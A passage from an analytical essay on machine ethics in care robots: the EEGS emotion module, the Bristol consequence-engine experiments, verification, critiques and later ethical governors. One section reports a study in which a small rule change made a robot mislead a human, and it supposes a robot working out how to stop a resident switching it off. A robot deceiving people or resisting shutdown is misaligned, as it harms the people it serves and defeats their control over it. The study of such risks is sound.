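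CoE = CoS × |QE|,

and the robot expresses the emotion with the highest CoE. For Ben, suppose that the robot has standards for itself and for his mother, and that their averages are those in the table.

| Emotion after the kick | Intensity | Size of QE | CoS (illustrative) | CoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.8 | −0.68 |
| Reproach | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Distress | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

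The robot expresses reproach, which in EEGS means disapproval or disappointment. Ojha and colleagues wanted this outcome, though in this version it depends on standards invented to produce it.

They say that the module combines two ethical theories. The standards represent duties, as in deontological ethics, and including other people's standards is meant to cover consequences, as in consequentialism. The second claim is hard to accept. A consequentialist would judge anger by its effects on Ben, such as frightening him or stopping him kicking, and the module doesn't predict these effects. Averaging standards about who may be angry with whom is at best a rough substitute for predicting them.

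The module also fails on an example that Ojha and colleagues use to justify it. They imagine a kind, well-regarded person who suddenly tries to stab your best friend. The standards oppose anger towards him, yet anger is the right response, so they include the emotion's intensity to let the situation override the standards. But the module multiplies the two terms, which has the opposite effect. If CoS for anger is −0.35, raising its intensity from 0.2 to 1 lowers CoE from about −0.07 to −0.34, so the angrier the robot's computed state, the less likely it is to express anger. With multiplication, the example works only if the standards themselves change rapidly. Adding the two terms, with suitable weights, would have allowed a strong enough emotion to override a standard.

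### Tests against simpler methods

Ojha and colleagues compared the module with two other ways of choosing an emotion. One picks the strongest emotion, as an earlier model called EMA does. The other, which the computer scientist Scott Reilly proposed, blends the active emotions into one.

The larger test used human raters. Four adults who did not know the purpose of the research wrote six scenarios containing 48 acts by one person towards another. The scenarios included a quarrel between husband and wife and a tense exchange between a café customer and a waiter. Ojha and colleagues recruited people through Facebook and mailing lists, received 153 responses, and randomly assigned respondents to one of two tasks. One group scored how good or bad each act would seem to its recipient, and EEGS used the average scores as input. The other group rated how likely the recipient was to feel each of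 the eight emotions.

For every act, the researchers ranked the emotions by these ratings and counted how many ranks separated EEGS's choice from the top one. The average distance was 2.42 when EEGS chose the strongest emotion, 2.31 when it blended emotions and 2.08 when it used the ethics module. All three methods did better than random selection, which would average 3.5. With each method, about 70% of the choices were among the three highest-rated emotions.

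The module therefore outperformed choosing the strongest emotion by a third of a rank, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 for each method, and Ojha and colleagues report no significance test. The task was also the wrong test of an ethical claim, because respondents guessed what a person would feel rather than judging what the person ought to show. If most people would feel angry with Ben but should hide it, a module that correctly selected reproach would score lower on this test.

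A smaller test used two of the scenarios. In one, a user played Rose, a care-home resident with dementia, and EEGS produced the responses of Lily, a robot nurse. The user performed the same acts three times, once for each selection method. The table shows the signed strength of Lily's response to some of these acts.

| What Rose does | Strongest emotion | Blended emotion | Ethics module |
|---|---|---|---|
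| Greets Lily | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Shouts at Lily | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Tries to slap Lily | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Blocks Lily's way out | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.23 |
| Apologises | −0.60 | −0.58 | 0.31 |

With the ethics module, Lily's response stayed mild after the attempted slap and turned positive at the apology. Ojha and colleagues conclude that its emotions were believable and socially acceptable. But they inferred acceptability from the lower negativity, without having residents, nurses or any other raters judge it. By that criterion, a robot that always smiled faintly would be even more acceptable. They acknowledge in a footnote that reducing negativity is not always ethical, for instance when someone goes easy on a loved one out of bias. Moreover, the module's response to the shout was the only negative one.

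The other scenario involved Andrew, a young boy who insults his companion robot's favourite wrestler, then shouts at the robot, slaps it and kicks it. For the kick, the values were −0.80 for the strongest emotion, −0.81 for the blend and −0.23 for the ethics module. However, fourteen of the fifteen published values for Andrew are identical to the corresponding values among the first fifteen for Rose, so an insult to the wrestler has exactly the same effect as a friendly greeting. Ojha and colleagues do not explain the match. It may be a copying error, but until somebody repeats the test, the results for Andrew give little support to the motivating example.

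### Acceptable to whom?

EEGS has no standards when it first runs. When it meets someone, it creates what Ojha and colleagues call neutral standards, though their examples include not being angry with a stranger and expressing joy. The standards then change with how the person behaves. If someone constantly mistreats the robot, the standard against showing them anger may change to permit it.

That is a poor way to protect a small child. Ben is three, which is why the robot shouldn't shout at him. His age doesn't change as he keeps kicking, yet by the twentieth kick anger may be permissible. The basic record of a person in EEGS contains a name, a familiarity and a degree of approval, but not age or illness. Designers can attach other information to an event, but the formulas for selecting an emotion don't use it. Rose has the same problem. She hits people because of her dementia, and the robot's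 standards would shift against her for it.

Other people's standards can make matters worse by outweighing the robot's own. Suppose that Rose has upset four residents, and that the robot now has standards of strength 0.5 permitting each of them to be angry with her. Its own standard against anger has a strength of 0.8. The average is (4 × 0.5 − 0.8)/5 = 0.24, so the module approves of anger towards Rose. A nurse, however, would have more reason to be gentle with a resident whose neighbours were angry with her.

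What is socially acceptable can therefore differ from what is ethical, even if EEGS works as intended. People in a group may accept unkindness towards an unpopular member, or object to a morally right response, such as visible disapproval of a carer who humiliates a resident. Ojha and colleagues note that ideas of acceptability vary between cultures, and confine their definition to encounters like their examples. This limit is reasonable for a first model, but it means the standards can be tested only against how people around the robot behave.

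A fixed rule against expressing anger to young children or people with dementia would handle both of their scenarios more reliably. This seems to be one of the uncontroversial cases for which *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends written principles. The robot would lose some of the flexibility that EEGS offers, and it would need to recognise who is a child. Learned standards seem better suited to smaller matters, such as how cheerful a particular resident likes the robot to be at breakfast.

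In Moor's terms, EEGS is closer than Paro to an explicit ethical agent, because it represents permissions and weighs them. But if asked to justify its restraint, as in Moor's test, the robot could cite only a standard against anger with a strength of 0.9, with no recorded reason for it.

### Scheutz's affect dilemma

Even if an improved module always selected a suitable expression, we would still have to ask whether a robot should have emotions to express. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, argues that every option has a moral drawback. He uses "affect" broadly, to include emotions, moods and feelings.

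If a robot without affect helps an old woman out of bed and shows no reaction when she winces, she may conclude that it doesn't care and feel hurt, because people interpret a lack of expression as an expression. If it displays sympathy it doesn't have, a clumsy display may hurt her too, and a convincing one may lead her to form an attachment that the robot cannot return. The robot or its makers could exploit that attachment. She could also come to depend on the robot even if nobody meant her to, and as with Paro, such dependence does not require deception. If engineers instead gave the robot real affect, they would have created something that can suffer, because its negative states would be bad for the robot itself.

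Scheutz thinks that people can't stop responding emotionally to such robots, and that commercial and scientific momentum makes it unrealistic to stop building them. He concludes that engineers should pursue real affect as the lesser evil. He argues that affect helps people decide quickly when they lack the time or information to calculate, and that it might help a robot avoid unethical acts in situations its designers did not foresee. He also thinks that sufficiently complex machines may develop emotional states whether or not anyone designs them, much as a computer can get stuck swapping data in and out of memory although no programmer wrote that behaviour.

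Scheutz's most contentious reason for giving robots real affect is that it would protect people from one-sided bonds. A robot that could suffer from unrequited love would make two-way relationships possible, and Scheutz proposes accepting some potential suffering by robots to reduce human suffering. But people exploit one another even though they can suffer, so it is unclear why a capacity to suffer would stop robots, or the companies that sell them, from exploiting people. Scheutz compares creating such robots both to having children and to farming animals. The second comparison seems closer, because the robots would bear the risk of suffering for someone else's benefit.

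EEGS probably belongs among the systems with fake affect. Its distress is a record with an intensity and a decay time, and it influences the robot's mood and later emotions. But according to Scheutz, an affective process also includes something like a desire, which disposes the agent to change the world. EEGS has goals, but the published design stops at selecting an emotion and leaves other researchers to decide what that emotion should make a robot do, so nothing in it yet disposes the robot to end its own distress.

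Scheutz also expected shallow models, which link perceptions directly to reactions, to fail in ways that distress people. Work with large language models has weakened that prediction for short encounters. Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Emotion Generation in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, an early commercial model, predict from the conversation so far which emotion a robot's face should show. The 47 participants sorted cards with the robot and rated these expressions as more appropriate than mismatched ones. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EMOTION*, used a language model to generate gestures for a humanoid robot. Online raters found some of the gestures at least as natural and understandable as those produced by human operators.

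These systems need no appraisal formulas, and they can draw on far more of a conversation than EEGS does with its single score. But a gesture may be natural and still be one the robot should not make. An engineer who wanted to know why the robot showed anger to Ben would also have no list of standards to inspect. With EEGS, the engineer could at least find the number that permitted the anger.

### Emotion as coordination between people and robots

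The philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano reject the choice between real and fake affect on which Scheutz's dilemma depends. In *Living with Robots* (2017), they argue that emotions are part of "affective coordination", in which people's expressions influence one another and help to settle how each is disposed to act towards the other. They reject the view that emotions are private states that a person first has and then expresses. When Rose shouts and a nurse steps back and lowers her voice, Rose may calm down or shout louder, and the nurse adjusts again, so the anger and the calm develop through their responses to each other.

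On this view, whether Lily can take part in the exchange and change in response to it matters more than whether she has an inner state that matches her expression. A robot with a fixed set of displays would be a limited partner, because Rose's responses could do little to alter what it did next. EEGS is somewhat less limited, since its moods and standards change with Rose's behaviour, but it still computes and approves the emotion inside the robot before Rose sees it.

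In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018), Damiano and Dumouchel oppose condemning social robots in advance because they encourage people to treat them as social partners. They propose a "synthetic ethics", in which people work out the moral questions through experiment and critical study of actual relations with robots, and learn about themselves in the process. A supporter would watch whether Rose became less frightened over several weeks, whether the nurses visited her less, and whether the other residents began to copy the robot, rather than ask whether −0.20 is the right response to an attempted slap.

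This approach would supply evidence that the tests of EEGS lack, but Rose may be unable to say that the relationship has become bad for her. A company can also redesign the robot's side of the relationship, while she has no such control over hers. Some harms are predictable enough that nobody should have to discover them by experimenting on a frightened resident or a small child. A care home could begin with a fixed rule against expressing anger to residents and let the nurses revise the robot's other responses as they saw how people reacted.

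## A humanoid robot that predicts harm before it acts

EEGS selects an emotion for a robot to show without predicting how the child in front of it will react. Alan Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, programmed robots to simulate what would happen to a person after each action the robot could take. An ethical layer then compares the results. This work dates from 2014 to 2017, but it is still worth studying because the layer ran on physical robots and its designers published its failures. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only one other pair of researchers, Michael and Susan Anderson, who had given physical robots moral principles.

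### From candidate actions to a choice

The ethical layer has four modules, which work in order:

1. The *generation module* lists possible actions. Some come from the robot's ordinary controller, and the module adds others that the controller might never propose, such as stopping a factory worker who is walking towards a dangerous machine.
2. The *prediction module* works out what each action would lead to, in this case by simulation.
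3. The *evaluation module* gives each predicted outcome a number, or simply passes or fails it, and can forbid an action or force one. It can also send its results back to the generation module. If opening a door would hit somebody, the generation module could then propose warning her first.
4. The *interpretation module* turns the result into an explanation that an untrained person can follow.

Vanderelst and Winfield did not build the interpretation module, though they saved detailed logs of the other three. Their robot could therefore choose an action but not give the justification Moor would ask for.

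They tested the layer on the Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall. A blue Nao carried the layer and a red one played the human. Two small tables, A and B, stood in the arena, and the researchers could designate either as dangerous. The layer assumed that the human would walk in a straight line to whichever table she was facing, and would stop if the robot came within half a metre of her. While she walked, the layer compared five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points along her predicted path.

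The safety score of either robot depends on its predicted final distance *d* from the danger, in metres:

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

The human's score is 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.92 half a metre away and almost 1 at a metre or more. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. They count the human as safe if her score is above 0.75, which means she is more than about 36 cm from the table.

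A second rule combines the two scores to imitate Asimov's laws, which rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. If the human is safe and has given no order, the rule adds the robot's score to the human's. Otherwise it uses only the human's score. The layer intervenes when the scores of the best and worst alternatives differ by more than 0.2.

Suppose the human is walking towards table A, which is dangerous, while the robot is on its way to table B. The table shows three of the robot's options, with illustrative distances.

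| Robot's action | Human's final distance from A | Robot's final distance from A | Human's score | Robot's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to B | 0 m | 2 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 (robot's score ignored) |
| Go to A and stand there | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Step into her path | 1 m | 0.5 m | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The robot steps into her path. Standing at A would also have kept her safe by the 0.75 threshold, so the robot's own safety accounts for most of the difference between those two options. If she had ordered it to go to B, its own safety score would no longer count, the totals would be 0.08, 0.92 and 1.00, and it would still block her.

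The score does not include her reason for going to A. She might know about the danger and have a good reason to go anyway, such as getting someone else away from it, but the robot would treat her exactly like a person who had not noticed the danger.

### The robot that failed to choose between two rescues

The Nao experiments developed from earlier work with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called their simulator a "consequence engine" and explained its logic using the example of a person about to walk into a hole. They rated danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10. If it goes ahead and to the right, it bumps into her at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them but keeps her out of the hole. Under their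 rule, the robot protects itself when all its actions leave the person equally safe and otherwise picks the action least dangerous for her, so in this case it chooses the collision.

In the experiments, the hole existed only in software, and overhead cameras tracked the robots. Every half second, a simulator on a nearby laptop predicted the results of about 30 possible actions over the next ten seconds. One or two other e-pucks stood in for people and could not detect the hole. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot moved into its path and diverted it every time.

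Winfield and colleagues then sent two stand-ins towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. In some of the failures, the robot wavered between the two until it was too late to reach either. Winfield (2014) called this dithering in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*.

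The robot wavered because the engine rated the two rescues equally and the controller kept no record of which one it had started. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to random variation in when and where the robots started, which sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one stand-in first. Committing to either rescue, even at random, would probably have saved more stand-ins. The later Nao version ignored small differences in score, partly to prevent this kind of switching.

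Winfield claimed only that the robot was "minimally ethical" and might be useful, not that it was ethical in any sense a philosopher would accept. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that if consequences matter morally at all, the robot takes one kind of moral consideration into account, but that this does not mean it can find the right action all things considered. The article adds that starting with consequences is practical because a simulator can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

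### Four experiments with humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to show that the Nao followed Asimov's order of priorities. All four used the same code and differed only in the starting goals, the orders and which table was dangerous.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot is heading for the dangerous table. The human stands still and gives no order. | It went to the safe table. |
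| The same, but the human orders it to go to the dangerous table. | It went to the dangerous table. |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table. | It blocked her path, then resumed its own journey. |
| The same, but the human has ordered the robot to go to the other table. | It blocked her path first, then carried out the order. |

The conditions favoured the robot. It could walk at 8 cm per second and the human at only 3, so it had time to intercept her. The red Nao's program also turned its head towards its goal, which made its destination easy to infer, but people often look at things they are not walking towards.

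In the second experiment, the robot obeys because the layer does not intervene. A spoken order replaces the robot's current goal, and the layer then ignores the robot's own safety. The human is standing still and is equally safe whatever the robot does, so the alternatives score the same and do not trigger the layer. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) revised the calculation to include one of the human's preferences. The later model assumes that she prefers the robot to follow her orders, and scores an action 1 if it carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if she has given none.

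In a further test in the 2016 account, Vanderelst and Winfield sent two humans towards two dangerous tables at different speeds. The robot tried to stop the slower one, who was further from danger, although one would expect it to stop the person closer to danger first and then try for the other. The layer selects the single action with the highest total score and can't plan two rescues in sequence. Vanderelst and Winfield had written every rule that produced this behaviour but had not foreseen it, and they concede that it could be regarded as unethical.

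The model of the human is probably the biggest obstacle to using this design in a care home. In the 2017 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that models for particular settings may be enough, and they cite working examples from other laboratories. One predicts when a robot shopping assistant should approach a customer, and another estimates a patient's comfort while a nursing robot called RIBA lifts her out of bed. These examples are encouraging for physical tasks with a clear measure of success, but there is no measure of humiliation or grief comparable to the distance to a hole.

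### Why the ethics sits in a separate layer

Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that human moral judgement probably uses the same mental processes as other decisions, but they give a robot a separate ethical layer for five engineering reasons. Engineers could standardise the layer and fit it to many robots. It can act as a fail-safe by checking each action just before the robot performs it. Inspectors can examine it without analysing the whole controller. An owner can switch to a different version for a different job or user. And because the layer holds all the data behind a decision, it can produce a report after an accident.

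The fail-safe argument suits a layer that only forbids actions. In an account on Robohub, the consequence engine runs alongside the controller and rules out actions. The Nao's layer also sends the robot to a new place, which may be directly in front of a walking person. If its prediction is wrong, the layer itself creates the hazard. A frail resident could fall if she stops suddenly because the robot has cut across her path, even though the ordinary controller would not have sent it there.

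The argument from accountability is better. Investigators can see from a log of scores that the robot blocked a resident because it predicted a final distance of 10 cm from the stairs. But they cannot learn from it why 36 cm would have been acceptable, because Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants behind that limit without a moral argument for them.

### What formal verification proved

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine. Model checking is a kind of formal verification that checks whether a stated property holds in every sequence of events a modelled system can produce, whereas experiments show how a robot behaved on particular runs.

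They needed a finite number of possible states, which the physical arena did not offer, so they rewrote the engine and placed it in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They also replaced the e-puck's weighted scores with a strict order of priority. The new engine first discards every action that is not best for the humans, and only then considers the robot. Their proofs therefore apply to this simplified program, not to the robot that dithered.

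Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that a human did not fall in if the robot had detected that she was in danger and had a safe path to her.

A second tool calculated that one human never fell into the hole, but the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to a far corner, because that was the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to that person. The engine had applied its priorities correctly, but before anyone was in detectable danger, the robot had moved to where it couldn't help.

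Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that led to the human falling in the hole only if every other action would also have led to it.

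They acknowledge that the program can't let a disaster for the robot outweigh a trivial harm to a person, and that it judges an outcome equally bad in every context. It also can't recognise that an action will leave the robot with only bad options later. They expect the program to be too simple for many situations, especially in the home, where privacy and reporting often conflict, as they do for the robot beside the weeping resident.

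Vanderelst and Winfield propose verification as the remedy for surprises like the rescue of the slower human. Verification can help, but a model checker tests only the properties that someone has specified. Designers who have seen the robot go to the wrong person can check whether it will always go to whoever is closest to danger, but they may not think to check this beforehand.

### The same design can work against people

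Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how much their layer depends on its designers' intentions. In a simple guessing game, the robot had the right answer and the stand-in for the human did not. With its original settings, the robot pointed out the right answer whenever the stand-in headed for the wrong one. A small change to the evaluation module's criteria made the robot compete with the stand-in for the reward, and another made the robot mislead the stand-in.

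A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. For example, a robot that could tell what comforts a lonely resident could also work out how to stop her from switching it off. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules against a secure server before operating, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent such misuse, that regulation is needed, and that people are responsible because robots are tools.

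This finding weakens one of their own five reasons, because if owners can easily replace one set of ethics with another, they can also choose a worse one.

### Sharkey's case for keeping robots out

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) rejects even the modest label "minimally ethical" for the hole-avoiding robot. She argues that keeping a stand-in out of a hole is a matter of safety, which requires an understanding of the physical surroundings, not of a social situation. In her view, moral competence is needed where the right answer is unclear and depends on what people mean by their actions. She applies the same test to Moor's cash machine, where there is no ambiguity about how much money it should pay out. The hole-avoiding robot also works in only one setting. Nobody would test whether it could save another robot from running out of power, because nobody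 programmed it to.

Sharkey also points out that the robot's preferences are its programmer's. It hesitated between two stand-ins because its program gave it no way to rank them. She cites Miller and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider a decision afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. Winfield's robots don't meet this condition because they kept no record of past decisions and their results. Because the robots cannot handle a variety of situations or justify what they do, Sharkey thinks they may belong with Moor's implicit ethical agents, such as the cash machine.

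She worries that if people call a robot ethical, they may put it in charge of decisions it can't make, and forget that those who built and deployed it are responsible for the results. She accepts that trying to program ethics may teach us something about ethics, but she sees an enormous gap between existing systems and human moral abilities, and little evidence that it will close soon. She concludes that the responsible course is to identify the roles that demand moral competence and keep robots out of them. Her examples include looking after children and old people, and even tending a bar, where someone has to decide which customers have had enough to drink.

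Her distinction between safety and ethics works well for the single rescue but less well once the person objects. The red Nao stopped when the robot blocked it, but a resident on her way to the stairs may insist on using them, as she has for forty years. Even a safety device must then give way or restrain her, and somebody must decide which, either in advance or on the spot. The point about the programmer's preferences is correct and matters for responsibility, but it does not show that the robot is useless, since a smoke alarm also reflects its designers' judgement about when to wake people.

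The bar example also shows how much her proposal would exclude. If serving drinks requires moral competence, so do most jobs in which a robot talks to people, including many that robots already do. Some of her evidence is dated, because she repeats a 2009 observation that robots could not reliably understand spoken orders, and language models have largely removed that obstacle. Her main argument does not depend on that observation, since a robot may understand an order perfectly and still misjudge whether to obey it.

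### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made a broader criticism in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They examined the reasons machine ethicists usually give for building machines with moral reasoning: that such machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, resist immoral use, reason better than people and improve our understanding of morality. They found these reasons inadequate and put the burden of proof on those who want to build the machines. They argued that the development of commercial artificial moral agents should stop until someone provides better reasons.

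The Bristol experiments support them on at least one point. A small change to the robot's program turned its helpful behaviour into deception, so the robot does not resist immoral use. The evidence on preventing harm is mixed. The e-puck saved the stand-in every time there was only one, but a barrier around the hole would have worked as well in that situation.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They weighed the arguments on both sides and concluded that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They also wanted the debate to move from blanket verdicts to asking which sort of agent is suitable, in which context and for what purpose.

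Formosa and Ryan's approach seems more useful for deciding what to do with the ethical layer. A robot that warns a confused resident about wet stairs may be worth having whether we call it safe or ethical, and a halt to commercial moral agents would not affect it if it is only a safety device. A robot that decides whether to tell a resident's daughter about the resident's drinking is different, because people disagree about the right answer and no experiment with the layer suggests that it could predict the consequences. But the approach needs somebody to draw these distinctions before the robot is sold, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins can fairly reply that a manufacturer has little reason to draw them strictly.

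### Successors in 2026

Recent designs still use a component that checks a robot's actions, like the governor that Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots before the Bristol work, but the component now recognises problems in a different way.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace the simulation with a small language model. They trained it on short descriptions of acts that people had labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. It reads a description of a robot arm's task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score,

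R = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*,

where *U* is the model's uncertainty and *V* is the variance of its two probabilities. If R reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

Unlike the Nao's layer, the model can respond to kinds of wrongdoing that don't involve distance. But it classifies a task from its description and takes no input from the room itself. Its accuracy was about 73%. It passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). The paper describes the governor as a conservative filter, which is hard to reconcile with a higher rate of missed dangers than of false alarms.

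*U* is largest when the model is least certain and *V* when it is most certain, so their sum changes little. Together they add between 0.05 and 0.1 to the score whatever the model predicts. The governor is therefore close to a plain threshold on *p*, and its treatment of uncertainty makes little difference.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, address a weakness that Dennis and colleagues had noted, namely that the consequence engine judges one action at a time. One reminder to drink is harmless, but twenty in an afternoon amount to nagging. Their filter is meant to keep a running total of how far the robot has strayed from its norms, which they call "mechanical guilt", and to consider where its behaviour is heading. At each step, it picks the action *u* that minimises

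(*u* − *u*₀)² + η × (violation of the norms),

where *u*₀ is the action the robot was going to take and η is the strength of the correction. The robot thus departs from its plan no more than it has to.

Suppose a robot plans to stop 0.2 m from a resident, but the norm is at least 0.5 m. If the violation is the shortfall in metres, the filter makes the robot stop at 0.2 + η/2 metres, up to a maximum of 0.5. With η = 0.4 it stops at 0.4 m, which still breaks the norm, and it complies only when η is 0.6 or more. A designer who sets η too low therefore permits small intrusions. Batzorig and colleagues intend the filter to cover fairness and privacy too, but this requires a function that measures how unfair or intrusive an action is, and writing that function is the hardest part.

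They also mention GRACE, another recent architecture, which separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of the robot's goals so that people can inspect and contest its decisions. The interpretation module that Vanderelst and Winfield left unbuilt had a similar aim.

The largest gap in the Bristol work is that a robot always played the person, and these proposals have not filled it. The 2026 governor was tried on simulated task descriptions, and Batzorig and colleagues call their results illustrative. Neither paper's abstract mentions human participants. In a care home trial, researchers would have to find out whether residents accept being stopped by a robot, and what they do when they think the robot is wrong.

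## Two care robots: one with written rules, one that learned its principle from cases

The Bristol robots dealt only with physical danger, but many wrongs in elder care are not physical. A caregiver may treat a man as stupid because his face no longer moves, or nag a woman about tablets she has decided not to take. Two groups in the United States built controllers for problems like these. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech wrote their robot's rules by hand, mostly from clinical manuals. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used an algorithm that derived a principle from cases people had already judged.

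### Why a masked face misleads

Parkinson's disease weakens control of the facial muscles, and some patients develop a blank expression called facial masking. They may enjoy a visit or feel hurt by a remark without their faces showing it. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) reports that even experienced caregivers see these patients as more depressed, less outgoing and less mentally able than patients without masking. Caregivers may then treat them worse, and the patients have lost one of the usual ways of showing that they mind.

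In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), Shim and Arkin propose a robot that sits in on these encounters and intervenes when either person's dignity is at risk. The governor decides when and how the robot intervenes. The project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a second component for milder trouble, which compares the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy and responds with gestures when the empathy falls short. The governor handles more extreme situations and can make the robot speak.

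### From withholding fire to interrupting people

Arkin's group first designed an ethical governor for armed military robots, in a 2009 technical report. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes it as a component between the robot's controller and its weapons. It lets the robot fire only if firing breaks no prohibition, such as the ban on attacking cultural landmarks, and the rules of engagement require it. It then looks for the weapon and aim likely to hit the target with the least harm to civilians. The group tested a prototype in simulation. They assumed that the robot could tell targets from civilians, and admitted that this was beyond existing technology in most situations. Matthias objected, in a 2011 paper summarised by Sharkey, that the governor was only an adviser because commanders could override it.

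A weapon's governor only needs to withhold permission, because a weapon can safely do nothing. But if a mediator does nothing, the quarrel continues, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules and linked each rule to things the robot can say or do.

### Six written rules

Shim and Arkin took their rules from the clinical literature and kept to kinds of trouble that a robot could detect.

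| Rule | What triggers it | A typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words | The same |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, other than with "uh-huh" or the like | The same |
| Withdrawal | The patient says nothing for a set time | A joke, or a question about whether she feels bad |
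| Leaving | A pressure sensor finds the patient's seat empty for a set time | A request to come back |
| Safety | The situation matches a risk on file for this patient, or endangers the caregiver | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

For the yelling rule, the robot measures the patient's average volume, α, in the first few minutes. It intervenes if her voice stays above α + τ for longer than a time T. The researchers set τ and T by experiment. For example, if α is 60 decibels, τ is 10 decibels and T is 3 seconds, the robot intervenes when she speaks above 70 decibels for more than 3 seconds. A patient who arrives angry raises her baseline, so she has to shout louder before the robot responds.

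A situation can trigger several rules at once. If a patient swears as the caregiver hands her a drug that once made her ill, both the safety rule and the foul-language rule apply. Safety has priority, so the robot asks them to stop, and it may add a calming gesture if its arms are free. It chooses at random among suitable phrases and gestures. It keeps a short record of what it has tried and stops using a response that did not end the problem.

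Five of the six rules cover only the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who sneers at her, talks over her or ignores her breaks none of them, although the researchers built the robot because caregivers misjudge patients. The rules probably focus on the patient because of their sources, which include a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse and a guide to handling angry patients. Both are meant for staff who have to manage patients, so they present the patient as the source of trouble.

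Pettinati and Arkin corrected much of this in their 2018 model. A robot using the model detects when a caregiver looks away, raises her voice or fails to respond to the patient's distress, and then tries to encourage empathy in the caregiver. The model draws on transformative mediation, in which a mediator helps people in conflict regain confidence and recognise each other's point of view.

### An expert's review and interviews about videos

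An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules for the 2015 paper. The expert wanted safety to come first and the patient's medical history to count for more, and told Shim and Arkin to reword the interventions so that they did not blame patients, because instructions from general manuals can be hurtful to people with Parkinson's. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and responses accordingly.

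Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati then put the governor on a humanoid robot, which they presented in 2017. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that this robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, when he stood up to leave, and when the other person asked him to take a medicine. The researchers staged and filmed four scenes, on yelling, silence, leaving and safety. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot had acted appropriately. The interviews gave the researchers suggestions for improving the rules and the robot's behaviour.

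This design can easily reveal an offensive phrase without subjecting anyone to it. But a viewer who finds "Let's calm down now" reasonable in a film may feel differently when a robot says it to her in front of her husband. The project page also defines the target population by age, whereas the 2015 plan was to consult people with Parkinson's and their caregivers.

In *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*, Draper and Sorell (2014) asked groups of potential users in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom about a robot designed to make an older person less rude. Some participants rejected the idea outright. A robot that tells a patient to stop swearing is open to the same objection, even if its designers intend to protect her dignity.

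### Duties that can override one another

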